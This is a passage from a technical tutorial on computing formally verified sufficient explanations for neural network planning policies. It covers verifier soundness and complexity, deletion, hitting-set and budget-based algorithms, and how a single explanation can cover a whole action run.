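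Action Schema Networks use exponential linear units, which output *t* when *t* is positive or zero and *e*ᵗ − 1 when it is negative. The encoding splits *t* into a positive part *p* and a negative part *q*, with *t* = *p* − *q* and a switch that forces one of them to be 0. The output is then *p* + *e*^(−*q*) − 1. The solver replaces the exponential curve with short straight segments, so this part of the encoding is approximate, unlike the encoding of a ReLU.

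### Why one query can be hard

The consistency query is as hard as 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem in logic, even when the policy has only one hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

We can turn such a formula into a policy with one ReLU per clause. Each ReLU's input is 1 minus the number of true terms in its clause, so it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃). The score for "wait" is 1 minus the sum of these outputs, and the score for "go" is always 0.5, so the policy waits in exactly those states that satisfy the whole formula. The empty partial state, which fixes nothing, is therefore a sufficient explanation of "go" exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.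 A sufficiency test that was always fast would thus also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, and every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

The organisers of the verification competition use the same idea to catch faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues report that one of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 random formulas translated into networks. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, and half are satisfiable. Because the correct answers are known, any wrong verdict can be spotted immediately.

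That benchmark also addresses a problem that anyone using such a tool on a planning policy will face. Inputs in these benchmarks range over real numbers, so a Boolean variable can take any value between 0 and 1. A proof for the whole range also covers the actual states, but a counterexample might have *x*₃ = 0.5, which does not correspond to any state. The benchmark therefore gives each network a second output that is positive whenever some input is not exactly 0 or 1, and accepts only counterexamples where this output is at most 0. For a single variable, *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) would work, since it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

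### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A *complete* verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An *incomplete* verifier is fast but may fail to prove a true statement because it works with an approximation of the network, usually bounds on what each unit can output.

A verifier that tracks only an interval for each unit can fail to confirm a sufficient explanation. Suppose we add two units to the original toy network, each computing 2 · ReLU(*x*₂), with one added to score(go) and the other subtracted from it. They cancel, so the policy has not changed and *x*₁ = 1 is still sufficient. But the verifier doesn't account for the two units always being equal. With *x*₁ = 1, it bounds *h*₁ between 1 and 2 and each new unit between 0 and 2, so its bounds on score(go) are 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. "Wait" scores 0.5, which falls inside that range, so the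 verifier can't confirm that *x*₁ = 1 is sufficient.

Many verifiers now get better bounds by bounding each unit with linear expressions in the inputs. Since *x*₂ is never negative, both new units equal 2*x*₂, so their terms cancel and "go" scores 1 + *x*₂, which is at least 1. If the new units were 2 · ReLU(4*x*₂ − 2), the input to each ReLU could be positive or negative, and the verifier would have to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. Even with the best choice of lines, it could then guarantee only that "go" scores at least −0.5.

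The solution is to split the problem into cases. If 4*x*₂ − 2 is negative, both units output 0. Otherwise, both are linear and cancel as before. This method, called *branch and bound*, computes bounds and, if they are not good enough, picks a unit, treats its two cases separately, and repeats. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a verifier that recomputes its bounds after every split, since each split narrows the ranges of later units. It can compute them in seven ways, from plain intervals to small mixed-integer programs. If *n* units can each be in either case, there may be 2ⁿ combinations, but good bounds usually settle most of them in large groups.

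SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Showing that an explanation is sufficient requires a proof, so splitting is worth the extra computation.

### When the verifier gives up

Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, so in practice any verifier may stop without an answer. An algorithm that looks for a small explanation can treat this like a refutation and keep the variable it was trying to drop. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, because the algorithm drops a variable only after the verifier proves that the remaining ones are enough, but it may be larger than necessary.

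In the toy network with the first pair of cancelling units, the interval verifier cannot prove that *x*₁ = 1 is sufficient. Fixing *x*₂ = 1 again shrinks every interval to a single number. "Go" then scores 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and "wait" scores 0.5, so the proof succeeds. The resulting explanation fixes two variables and covers two states, while the smallest one covers four.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show the same effect on a small breast-cancer classifier with nine inputs. Their example explanation keeps three features, one because the verifier found a counterexample and two because it ran out of time. Anyone who reads explanations to find out what a policy relies on could therefore be misled, since a person's gender may appear in the explanation because of a timeout even if the policy ignores it completely.

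### How a wrong answer arises

A false proof does much more damage than a false counterexample. It puts states into the family that do not belong there, and no single run of the policy is likely to expose it. A false counterexample only loses some coverage, and running the policy on the state in question can catch it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that penalises both errors, with 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. The 2026 edition kept these rules, and its most error-prone entry gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Such a bug would make explanations larger but not false.

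Mixed-integer solvers accept small violations of their constraints. Selvey and colleagues let a unit's on/off variable differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁹, so a unit with an upper bound of 1,000 can output a millionth while it is supposedly off. They also excluded ten problems in which the solver had violated some constraint by more than 0.5. This threshold is lenient because a smaller violation could still change which action scores highest. Their results are good evidence about how large the explanations are, but I would not treat every explanation as proved.

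A solver cannot easily distinguish a tie from a very small difference in score. If another action beats *a* by less than the solver's tolerance, the solver may treat the two as tied, break the tie in favour of *a*, and miss a real counterexample. Searching only for actions that beat *a* by at least some small margin has a similar problem, because it misses any that win by less. It is safer to search for another action that scores at least as high as *a*, although some of the counterexamples found will be ties that *a* would have won.

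**Rounding.** A verifier usually reasons about exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the policy rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a correct result about the exact network may not hold for the program that runs, and demonstrates this gap for every verifier tested. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can vary between runs, so the policy might give different actions for the same state.

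One can guard against rounding errors by requiring the chosen action's score to lead by a margin. In the original toy network, fixing *x*₁ = 1 puts "go" at least 0.5 ahead, so rounding errors of less than 0.25 in each score cannot change the decision. This works only if the errors have been bounded for the program that will be used and the machine it will run on.

The competition has also changed its rules on numerical error. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input constraints by a small amount, so one tool could prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

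Bugs in a verifier can make its proofs unsound. In a 2023 competition, one team's verifier reported proofs of every statement in a benchmark of image classifiers. No other entrant could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of how the tool used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and offers a systematic test. It uses 26 networks trained to have a total of 206 hidden counterexamples, which are known in advance but hard for the usual search methods to find. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including the one that has since won the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

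Ideally a verifier would supply a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Marabou can do this in some of its modes. For each case, it records how to combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the toy network with *x*₁ = 1, an exception would need 0.5 ≥ 1 + *x*₂. Adding *x*₂ ≥ 0 gives 0.5 ≥ 1, which is false. A checker only has to repeat that addition. Ladner and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs may become more urgent as AI writes more of the verifiers. Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner and had no recorded errors.

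### What verifiers can handle now

The competition's results on very large networks are a poor guide to how verifiers will perform on planning queries. Most of the large benchmarks let each pixel of an image vary only slightly, so most units keep the same sign and the verifier has few cases to split. Planning queries allow wider ranges, so many more units can take either sign.

Benchmarks with wide input ranges are closer comparisons, but their networks are much smaller. One set covers safety certificates for control systems, where the property has to hold throughout a bounded state space. These networks have two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Another uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished.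 The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

Some queries remain hard even when the perturbations are small. The organisers took six image classifiers trained to be robust and gave the winning verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries. It ran out of time on 5% of all queries and on 14% of those for the worst network.

Finding an explanation takes many queries, and proving it minimal requires a definite answer about every variable kept in it. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier methods could find provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, a standard method given 60 seconds per query produced valid explanations. But after several hours per image it had found no counterexamples, so it was unclear which of the remaining pixels were needed.

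## Finding a small explanation for one decision

A verifier can test a candidate explanation, but it doesn't choose which candidates to test. Finding a minimal explanation takes at most one query per variable, so a state with 40 variables needs at most 40 queries. Testing every subset of those variables would take about 1.1 trillion queries, which is far too many.

### Deleting one variable at a time

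The usual algorithm starts from the complete state *s*, which always explains its own decision, and tries to drop each variable once:

```
z := s
for each variable x, in some order:
    if the verifier proves that z without x explains π(s):
        remove x from z
return z
```

For Yvette's first action, driving to the cash machine, the algorithm drops "Friday" and "sunny" and has to keep the other three facts. After five queries, it returns the explanation we already know, "no cash, no pass, at home".

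The result is always sufficient because *z* starts out sufficient and changes only when the verifier has proved that the smaller partial state is also sufficient.

The result is also minimal, meaning that no variable can be dropped from the final *z*. When the algorithm tested a variable *x* that remains in the final *z*, it held a partial state *z*′ that contained everything in the final *z* and perhaps more. It kept *x* because *z*′ without *x* was not sufficient. The final *z* without *x* is therefore not sufficient either, because adding variables to a sufficient explanation, with their values in *s*, always gives another sufficient explanation.

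By the same argument, one pass is enough, because once a variable is found to be necessary, dropping others cannot make it unnecessary. But the proof assumes that the verifier answers every query, so a timeout can leave an unnecessary variable in the result.

Selvey and colleagues use this algorithm for single decisions of a policy. The algorithm is older than neural network verification. Huang and Marques-Silva note in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) that it copies a standard method for finding which constraints make a problem impossible to solve.

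A sufficient explanation must include the variables in the action's precondition, so they need no test. For every other variable *x*, it is worth running the policy on a few random completions of *z* without *x* before calling the verifier. If the policy chooses a different action on any of them, *z* without *x* is not sufficient and the verifier call is unnecessary.

The search can also start from any smaller explanation that is known to be sufficient. A heuristic tool such as Anchors can suggest a candidate, and a single query checks whether it is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that Anchors took about a second per image, and that its suggestions were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small photographs. Most suggestions therefore fail the check, but each failure adds only one query to the search.

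### Why the order matters

Suppose a policy has three Boolean variables and the same structure as the braking example. It goes if *x*₁ is true or if *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both true, and otherwise waits. In the state (1, 1, 1) it goes. If we try to drop *x*₁ first, we succeed, because *x*₂ = *x*₃ = 1 is enough to make the policy go. We then have to keep *x*₂ and *x*₃, so the explanation fixes two variables and its family has 2 states. If we try *x*₁ last, we drop *x*₂ and *x*₃ and keep only *x*₁, which gives a family of 4 states.

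With more variables, the gap can be enormous. Suppose the policy goes if *x*₁ is true or if *x*₂ to *x*₄₀ are all true. In the state where every variable is true, trying to drop *x*₁ first leaves an explanation that fixes the other 39 variables and covers two states. Any other order leaves an explanation that fixes only *x*₁ and covers about 550 billion states. A random order starts with *x*₁ only one time in 40, so running the algorithm twice with random orders and keeping the smaller explanation would almost certainly avoid the bad case.

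There is always an order for trying to drop variables that leads to a smallest explanation. If we first try the variables outside a smallest explanation, we can drop all of them, because the remaining variables always contain that explanation. We don't know this order in advance, so in practice we guess which variables matter least and try those first.

VeriX, a system that computes proved explanations for image classifiers, made this guess by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the network's confidence. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, VeriX+. VeriX+ varies one feature at a time over its whole permitted range, holds the others fixed, and computes a lower bound on the chosen class's score. It puts the features with the highest lower bounds first.

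In the toy network from the discussion of verifiers, the policy outputs "go" in the state (1, 1, 0). "Go" scores at least 2 if only *x*₃ varies, at least 1 if only *x*₂ varies, and at least 0 if only *x*₁ varies. We therefore try dropping *x*₃ first, then *x*₂, then *x*₁, and are left with *x*₁ = 1, the smallest explanation.

On a convolutional network that recognises German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), the new ordering cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356, a reduction of about 38%. Explanations shrank by 17% on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and by only 5% on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

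De Palma and colleagues rank features by a lower bound on the chosen class's lead over its closest rival, because the verifier has to prove that this lead stays positive. The argument is reasonable, but the measured benefit is small. On traffic signs and photographs, their ordering made explanations at most 9% smaller than VeriX+'s ordering did. On digits, the version with tighter bounds sometimes made them about a third larger.

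All these rankings treat each variable separately, so they can miss combinations. We can build the "*x*₁, or *x*₂ and *x*₃" policy as a network in which "go" scores *x*₁ + ReLU(*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 1) and "wait" scores 0.5. In the state (1, 1, 1), "go" scores 2, and changing any one variable lowers it to 1. The three variables therefore tie, so the ranking doesn't show that *x*₁ should come last.

For verification, there may be better reasons to prefer one order over another. Trying variables with large domains early, such as the day of the week, should give a larger family. Variables that appear in a safety property can go last, which makes them more likely to stay. To check whether a decision depends on someone's gender, one can try gender first, so that it stays only if changing it alone changes the action (or the verifier times out).

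### Testing several variables at once

When an explanation is small, most queries end with the variable being dropped, so it would be quicker to drop many with one query. VeriX+ does this with a kind of binary search. It first checks whether it can drop the whole first half of the variables. If so, it drops them all after that single query and moves on to the second half. If not, it splits the first half in two and repeats.

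This gives the same explanation as testing the variables one by one in the same order. If we can remove a whole group, we can also remove its members one at a time, because each intermediate partial state contains the final one and is therefore also sufficient.

If only the last of 40 variables is needed, binary search takes about a dozen queries instead of 40. But if all 40 are needed, binary search takes 63, because every query about a group fails.

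VeriX+ also saves time inside each query. A verifier often compares the chosen class with one rival at a time. VeriX+ starts with the rival that has the highest score on the original input, since that rival is the most likely to overtake the chosen class. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, this change cut the average time per explanation from 439 seconds to 399. Adding binary search cut it to 46 seconds, and adding the better ordering cut it to 42, a total saving of 90%.

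*QuickXplain*, a 2004 algorithm for finding conflicts among constraints, also works on groups. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, if the algorithm cannot drop the first half, it tries to drop the second half before splitting the first. This changes the order as the algorithm runs, sometimes for the better.

For the same three-variable policy in the state (1, 1, 1), with the unlucky order *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, suppose both binary search and QuickXplain start by trying to drop *x*₁ and *x*₂ together. This fails because *x*₃ alone is not enough to determine the decision. Binary search then tries *x*₁, drops it, and ends with *x*₂ and *x*₃. QuickXplain instead tries *x*₃ next and drops it. It then cannot drop *x*₁ but can drop *x*₂, so it ends with *x*₁ alone.

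With 40 variables, QuickXplain takes between 6 and 78 queries. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it helped most when the order was poor. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it reduced explanations from 569 to 506 pixels with the old ordering, but only from 355.8 to 355.3 with the new one. With the new ordering, it also took about 30% longer than binary search.

Group tests stop saving time when explanations are large. De Palma and colleagues found that binary search was usually slower than testing pixels one by one on convolutional networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. Group tests also help little when there are few variables. Huang and Marques-Silva used simple deletion on networks with five inputs because their first tests suggested that QuickXplain would need more queries.

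### The smallest explanation

Another approach starts from how the decision could change. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of variables such that changing some or all of them, with the rest fixed, can change the decision. In the state (1, 1, 1), the policy above stops going if *x*₁ and *x*₂ both become false, or if *x*₁ and *x*₃ both do, but no single change is enough. The contrastive explanations are therefore {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}.

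A sufficient explanation has to fix at least one variable from each contrastive explanation, or the decision could change. Conversely, fixing at least one variable from every contrastive explanation is sufficient. If some completion got a different action, the variables on which it differs from *s* would include a whole contrastive explanation. But at least one of those variables is fixed to its value in *s*, so no such completion exists.

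A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Their proof rests on a 1980s theorem about diagnosing faults.

An example from Ignatiev and colleagues shows how useful this is. A decision tree predicts that a user will skip anything long, read anything short in a new thread, and read a short follow-up only if the author is known. The case to explain is short, in a new thread and by a known author, so the prediction is "read". They inspect the tree and conclude that "short and new thread" is the only minimal explanation. But the prediction changes if the length changes, or if the thread and the author both change, so the contrastive explanations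 are {length} and {thread, author}. These have two minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}. The first is the explanation they found. The second gives "short and known author", which is also sufficient, but they missed it even though the tree has only four features.

A *smallest* hitting set gives a smallest explanation, and we do not need to list all the contrastive explanations first:

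```
C := an empty collection of sets
repeat:
    H := a smallest set of variables that hits every set in C
    if the verifier proves that fixing H explains π(s):
        return H
    otherwise, take the verifier's counterexample and
    add to C the set of variables on which it differs from s
```

Any sufficient explanation must include at least one variable from every set in C, so it has at least as many variables as H. If H is sufficient, no explanation can be smaller. The loop ends because each new set contains no member of H, so the same H never repeats.

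For the policy above, H starts empty. Suppose the first counterexample is (0, 0, 1), which adds {*x*₁, *x*₂}, and the next H is {*x*₂}. The verifier might then return (0, 1, 0), which adds {*x*₁, *x*₃}. The smallest set that hits both is {*x*₁}, and fixing *x*₁ is sufficient.

If the loop takes too long and we stop it early, the size of H is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. For example, if deletion has found an explanation with nine variables and H has reached eight, the smallest explanation has at most one fewer variable. We can also look for the largest family instead of the fewest variables. To do this, we give each variable a weight equal to the logarithm of its domain size and choose the H with the lowest total weight.

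Running the policy can supply much of the information in C. A world with 40 Boolean variables has 40 single changes and 780 pairs of changes, so testing them all takes 820 runs and no verifier. If changing one variable alone changes the action, every explanation must fix that variable, and if changing two together changes it, every explanation must fix at least one of them.

In their work on reactive systems, Bassan and colleagues note that finding a smallest hitting set is hard, but that modern optimisation software often handles the problem well. Using contrastive explanations to find a smallest explanation is often faster than searching for one directly. The team applied these ideas to neural controllers from two navigation benchmarks and obtained both minimal and smallest explanations.

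In the worst case, though, finding a small explanation is harder than verification. For ReLU networks with Boolean inputs and two output classes, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that checking whether a given explanation is sufficient is coNP-complete. It also proves that deciding whether a sufficient explanation with at most *k* variables exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP given instant answers to NP problems.

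Checking sufficiency means determining whether all completions of a given set of fixed variables get the same action. Finding the smallest explanation is harder because it also means searching for a set of *k* variables that passes this check. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 variables out of 40. Deletion avoids this search by permanently dropping each variable as soon as the verifier confirms that the remaining ones are sufficient, so its explanation may be larger than the smallest one.

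Barceló and colleagues also proved that the problem is easy for a network with no hidden layer. The chosen action's lead over its rival is then a weighted sum of the inputs, so changing a variable can reduce the lead by at most a set amount, whatever values the other variables take. Suppose the lead is 5 and these maximum reductions are 1, 1, 2 and 4 for the four variables. We can leave the first three open, because together they can reduce the lead by at most 4, and we have to fix only the last. Opening the variables with the smallest maximum reductions first always gives a smallest explanation.

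Deeper networks can instead be trained to have small explanations, as in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025). But a verifier also has to handle networks that weren't trained this way, and several recent methods make deep networks easier to analyze.

### Using a budget

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget idea to deep networks. It first computes linear upper bounds on how far each rival class can get ahead of the chosen one. As in the network with no hidden layer, these bounds limit how much dropping each feature can add to a rival's lead. If the total for a group of features stays within the budget for every rival, the whole group can be dropped from the explanation at once.

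Checking the features separately would not justify this. In the state (1, 1, 1) of the three-variable policy, we can drop any one variable but not all three. Adding the costs accounts for the effect of changing several features together.

With more than one rival, choosing the largest group of features becomes a hard packing problem, so FAME picks features greedily. In a single round, this was about ten times as fast as solving the problem exactly, and the explanations were only about six to nine pixels larger on average.

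Linear bounds get looser as more features vary. FAME therefore starts with bounds that hold when at most a certain number of features change, drops a group of features, and computes new bounds. When it can't drop any more groups, it tests the remaining features with the same fast bounds, one at a time or in small groups. The resulting explanation is sufficient but not always minimal, because the bounds may be too loose to show that a feature is irrelevant. VeriX+ can then use an exact verifier to make it minimal.

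The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
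| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was up to 25 times as fast as VeriX+. Its explanations were smaller on three of the four networks, even though VeriX+'s were minimal and FAME's were not. An input can have many minimal explanations, and the order in which VeriX+ tested features often led to a larger one. On the last network, the exact verifier removed nothing from FAME's explanations and accounted for nearly all of the 138 seconds. That time went to proving the explanations minimal, which does not add any states to the family.

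Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a residual network, a deeper design with connections that skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They believe these are the first formal explanations for this kind of network.

### Using a smaller network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* answers most queries on a simplified copy of the network. It merges neurons that behave similarly and tracks the error this introduces, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the chosen class's range lies entirely above the others, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

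If the ranges overlap, the method takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it through the original. If the class changes in the original too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

The three-input toy network from that paper shows both outcomes. With the last two inputs fixed, merging all three hidden neurons puts the first class's score between 12 and 28 and the second's between 31 and 59, so the second class still scores higher. With only the last input fixed, the ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. Separating one neuron from the merged group narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the last input alone is sufficient.

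Given enough time, this method returns the same explanation as ordinary deletion. It took 41% less time on digits, 36% less on photographs and 56% less on traffic signs, though each traffic sign image still took almost three hours. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for deletion on the full network.

### Reusing earlier queries

Consecutive queries in a search differ by only a few variables, yet most methods start each one from scratch. *FaVeX*, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, saves the cases into which the verifier split the last query and starts the next query from them. It also stores the input that came closest to changing the decision. When a new feature becomes free, FaVeX first varies only that feature in the stored input. It uses binary search only until it finds a single feature that it cannot drop, then tests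 the rest one by one.

On traffic-sign networks with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took 30 seconds per explanation, compared with 477 for binary search and 688 for plain deletion. Most of the speedup came from the near misses. Reusing cases helped on these small networks but not on the large ones.

De Palma and colleagues also change what happens after a timeout. Their alternative counts the unresolved feature as part of the explanation but lets it vary in later queries instead of keeping it fixed. The verifier then searches a larger region, so it finds counterexamples more often. If it finds a proof, that proof also holds for the smaller region, so the feature being tested can safely be left out of the explanation.

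On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, this cut the time per image from four hours to 74 minutes. The standard approach had found no counterexamples at that size. The explanations averaged 457 pixels, more than half of the picture, and 207 of those pixels had a counterexample. These averages come from only three images.

A counterexample also doesn't necessarily show that the feature under test is needed, because it may change unresolved features too. In the breast-cancer example, the standard search proved that it could drop the eighth feature. The alternative kept that feature along with the original three, because of a counterexample that apparently also depends on changing an unresolved feature. A reader might conclude that the decision needs the eighth feature, although the other three are sufficient without it.

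### From images to policies

Almost all of these experiments used image classifiers, and the speed-ups may not carry over to policies. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while a planning state may have a few dozen variables. Deletion then needs only a few dozen queries, so there is less to gain from testing variables in groups.

Each query may be harder, though, because planning variables vary more widely than the pixels in these experiments, which could usually change by 1% to 25% of their range. Sensitivity rankings, FAME's costs and merged neurons all rely on bounds that get looser as the inputs vary more. I expect FAME to be affected most, because it drops features only when the bounds are tight enough.

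When several yes/no inputs represent one discrete variable, such as Yvette's location, an algorithm built for pixels would try to drop each input separately. It should instead treat them as one variable and judge the effect of opening that variable by the worst case over the places where she could be. Boumazouza and colleagues say that their method can handle discrete inputs. De Palma and colleagues expect similar behaviour on other kinds of data but warn that discrete inputs may require substantial changes.

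Policies are easier in one respect, because a newly opened Boolean variable has only one other value. FaVeX's near-miss search therefore reduces to running the policy on a few stored states with that variable flipped.

Some evidence comes from control problems. Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions of the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, although they let the inputs vary only slightly. Wu and colleagues tested VeriX+ on a transformer that helps steer a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. The new ordering and binary search cut the average explanation from 150 pixels to 91 and the time from 749 seconds to 378. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from its intended path, so the explanation guarantees that this estimate stays within a tolerance but doesn't guarantee that the aircraft takes a particular action.

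### Choosing a method

The table is a guide to where to start. Its boundaries are rough because they come mostly from images and depend on how widely the inputs vary.

| Problem | Method |
|---|---|
| Up to about 20 Boolean variables, any network that runs quickly | Run the policy in every state (about a million) and check candidates against the list |
| Up to about 100 ReLUs | Deletion with a complete verifier, or hitting sets if the explanation must be the smallest |
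| Hundreds or thousands of ReLUs | Deletion with a sensitivity ordering, reusing earlier queries or merging neurons |
| Tens of thousands of ReLUs or more | FAME first, then an exact verifier on the remaining variables for as long as time allows |

The choice of method depends as much on the purpose of the explanation as on the size of the network. Someone who wants to extend a test result to more states needs a proof of sufficiency, but can accept a few unnecessary variables. Once a fast method has found an explanation, it may be better to use the remaining time to explain a second state than to prove that the first explanation is minimal. Hitting sets are worth trying when each extra variable greatly reduces the number of states covered, for example because its domain has many values, or when deleting variables in different orders gives explanations of very different sizes.

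To show what the policy relies on, the search should save the counterexample that kept each variable in the explanation. This is a state that matches the original state on all the other variables in the explanation but gets a different action. Anyone can check it by running the policy once. If a variable has no counterexample, the search may have kept it only because a check timed out.

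## Finding an explanation for a whole run

A partial state explains a run of 20 actions only if it determines all 20 decisions, each made in a different state. The deletion algorithm can explain each decision separately, but that would give 20 partial states, each for a different moment. For verification, we need a single partial state that describes the start of the run. We can still search for it by deletion, but we have to change the test for sufficiency.

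### One query for the whole run

The direct method puts the whole run into one query. Given the recorded actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a candidate *z*, it asks the solver to

find a state *s*′₁ such that *z* ⊆ *s*′₁ and, for at least one step *i*, π(*s*′ᵢ) ≠ *a*ᵢ,

where *s*′ᵢ₊₁ is the result of applying the effect of *a*ᵢ to *s*′ᵢ. If no such state exists, *z* explains the run.

The query keeps applying the recorded actions even after the policy departs from them, so the later states may not belong to any real run. This does no harm because the first departure always happens in a state the policy really reaches, and one departure is enough to reject *z*.

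The difficulty is the size of the query, which contains a copy of the state and the network for every step. A run of 20 actions in a world with 40 variables needs 800 state variables and 20 networks. If one copy of the network has 15 units that can fall on either side of zero, 20 copies may have 300. The worst-case number of combinations then rises from about 33,000 to 2³⁰⁰. Good bounds remove most of these cases, but the solver also has to work out at which step the policy might depart from the record. Selvey and colleagues described this method mainly as a baseline and expected it to work only for short runs.

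### Splitting the run into single decisions

The copies turn out to be unnecessary. Let *z*₁ be *z*, and let *z*ᵢ₊₁ be the progression of *z*ᵢ through *a*ᵢ, as before. The main theorem of Selvey and colleagues states that

*z* explains *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ if and only if *z*ᵢ explains *a*ᵢ for every step *i*.

One query with *n* copies of the network can therefore give way to *n* queries with one copy each.

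If every *z*ᵢ explains its own action, then the policy takes the whole action sequence from any completion of *z*. Since *z*₁ is *z*, the policy takes *a*₁ in that completion. The action *a*₁ assigns the same values in this state as in *z*₁, so the next state is a completion of *z*₂, and the policy takes *a*₂. The same argument applies to each later step.

This half of the proof requires effects to be unconditional. If the effect of *a*₁ depended on a variable that *z* does not fix, it would assign different values in different runs, and there would be no single *z*₂ to test.

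The theorem also requires the policy to pick only applicable actions. Suppose a robot's policy is to open the door if it is closed and walk through if it is open, but opening the door requires a key. From a state with a key and a closed door, the robot opens the door and walks through. The partial state "door closed" explains the first action, and its progression "door open" explains the second. But a robot without a key would keep trying to open the door and never get through. The theorem does not apply to this policy, which picks an inapplicable action when the robot has no key. A policy that meets the assumption does something else in that case, so the verifier finds the exception at the first step and keeps the key in the explanation. Action Schema Networks meet the assumption because they choose the highest-scoring applicable action. Other networks may need a similar filter for the theorem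 to apply.

**From the run to the steps.** Suppose *z* explains the run, and let *t* be any completion of *z*ᵢ. As shown above, undoing the first *i* − 1 actions turns *t* into a completion of *z* whose run reaches *t* at step *i*. Since *z* explains the run, the policy takes *a*ᵢ in *t*. This holds for every completion *t* of *z*ᵢ, so *z*ᵢ explains *a*ᵢ.

This half needs the same two assumptions. The earlier actions lead back to *t* only if they are applicable along the way and have the same effects as in the recorded run. They are applicable because the policy chose them.

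The first half of the theorem alone guarantees that an explanation is correct. The second half helps keep the explanation small by ensuring that every counterexample, at any step, traces back to a start state from which the policy actually behaves differently, which anyone can confirm by running the policy from that state. Otherwise, the verifier might reject a candidate because of a state that no run in the family can reach, and the search would keep a variable unnecessarily.

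### The algorithm

The theorem slots into the deletion algorithm as follows, where z1, …, zn are always the progressions of the current z:

```
run π from s and record the actions a1, ..., an
z := s
for each variable x, in some order:
    for each step i from 1 to n:
        if the verifier does not prove that zi without x explains ai:
            keep x and go on to the next variable
        if ai overwrites x:
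            stop checking steps
    remove x from z
return z
```

The second "if" saves many queries. Once an action has overwritten *x*, the value of *x* in later states of the run doesn't depend on its starting value. Dropping *x* from *z* therefore leaves the later *z*ᵢ unchanged, and the algorithm has already established that those explain their actions.

Suppose that Yvette's state also recorded whether her engine is warm, and that driving to the cash machine warms it. The algorithm could test "engine cold" with a single query. If she drives to the machine whether the engine is warm or cold, the algorithm can drop the variable at once, even if a later decision depends on the engine, because by then the engine is warm in every run.

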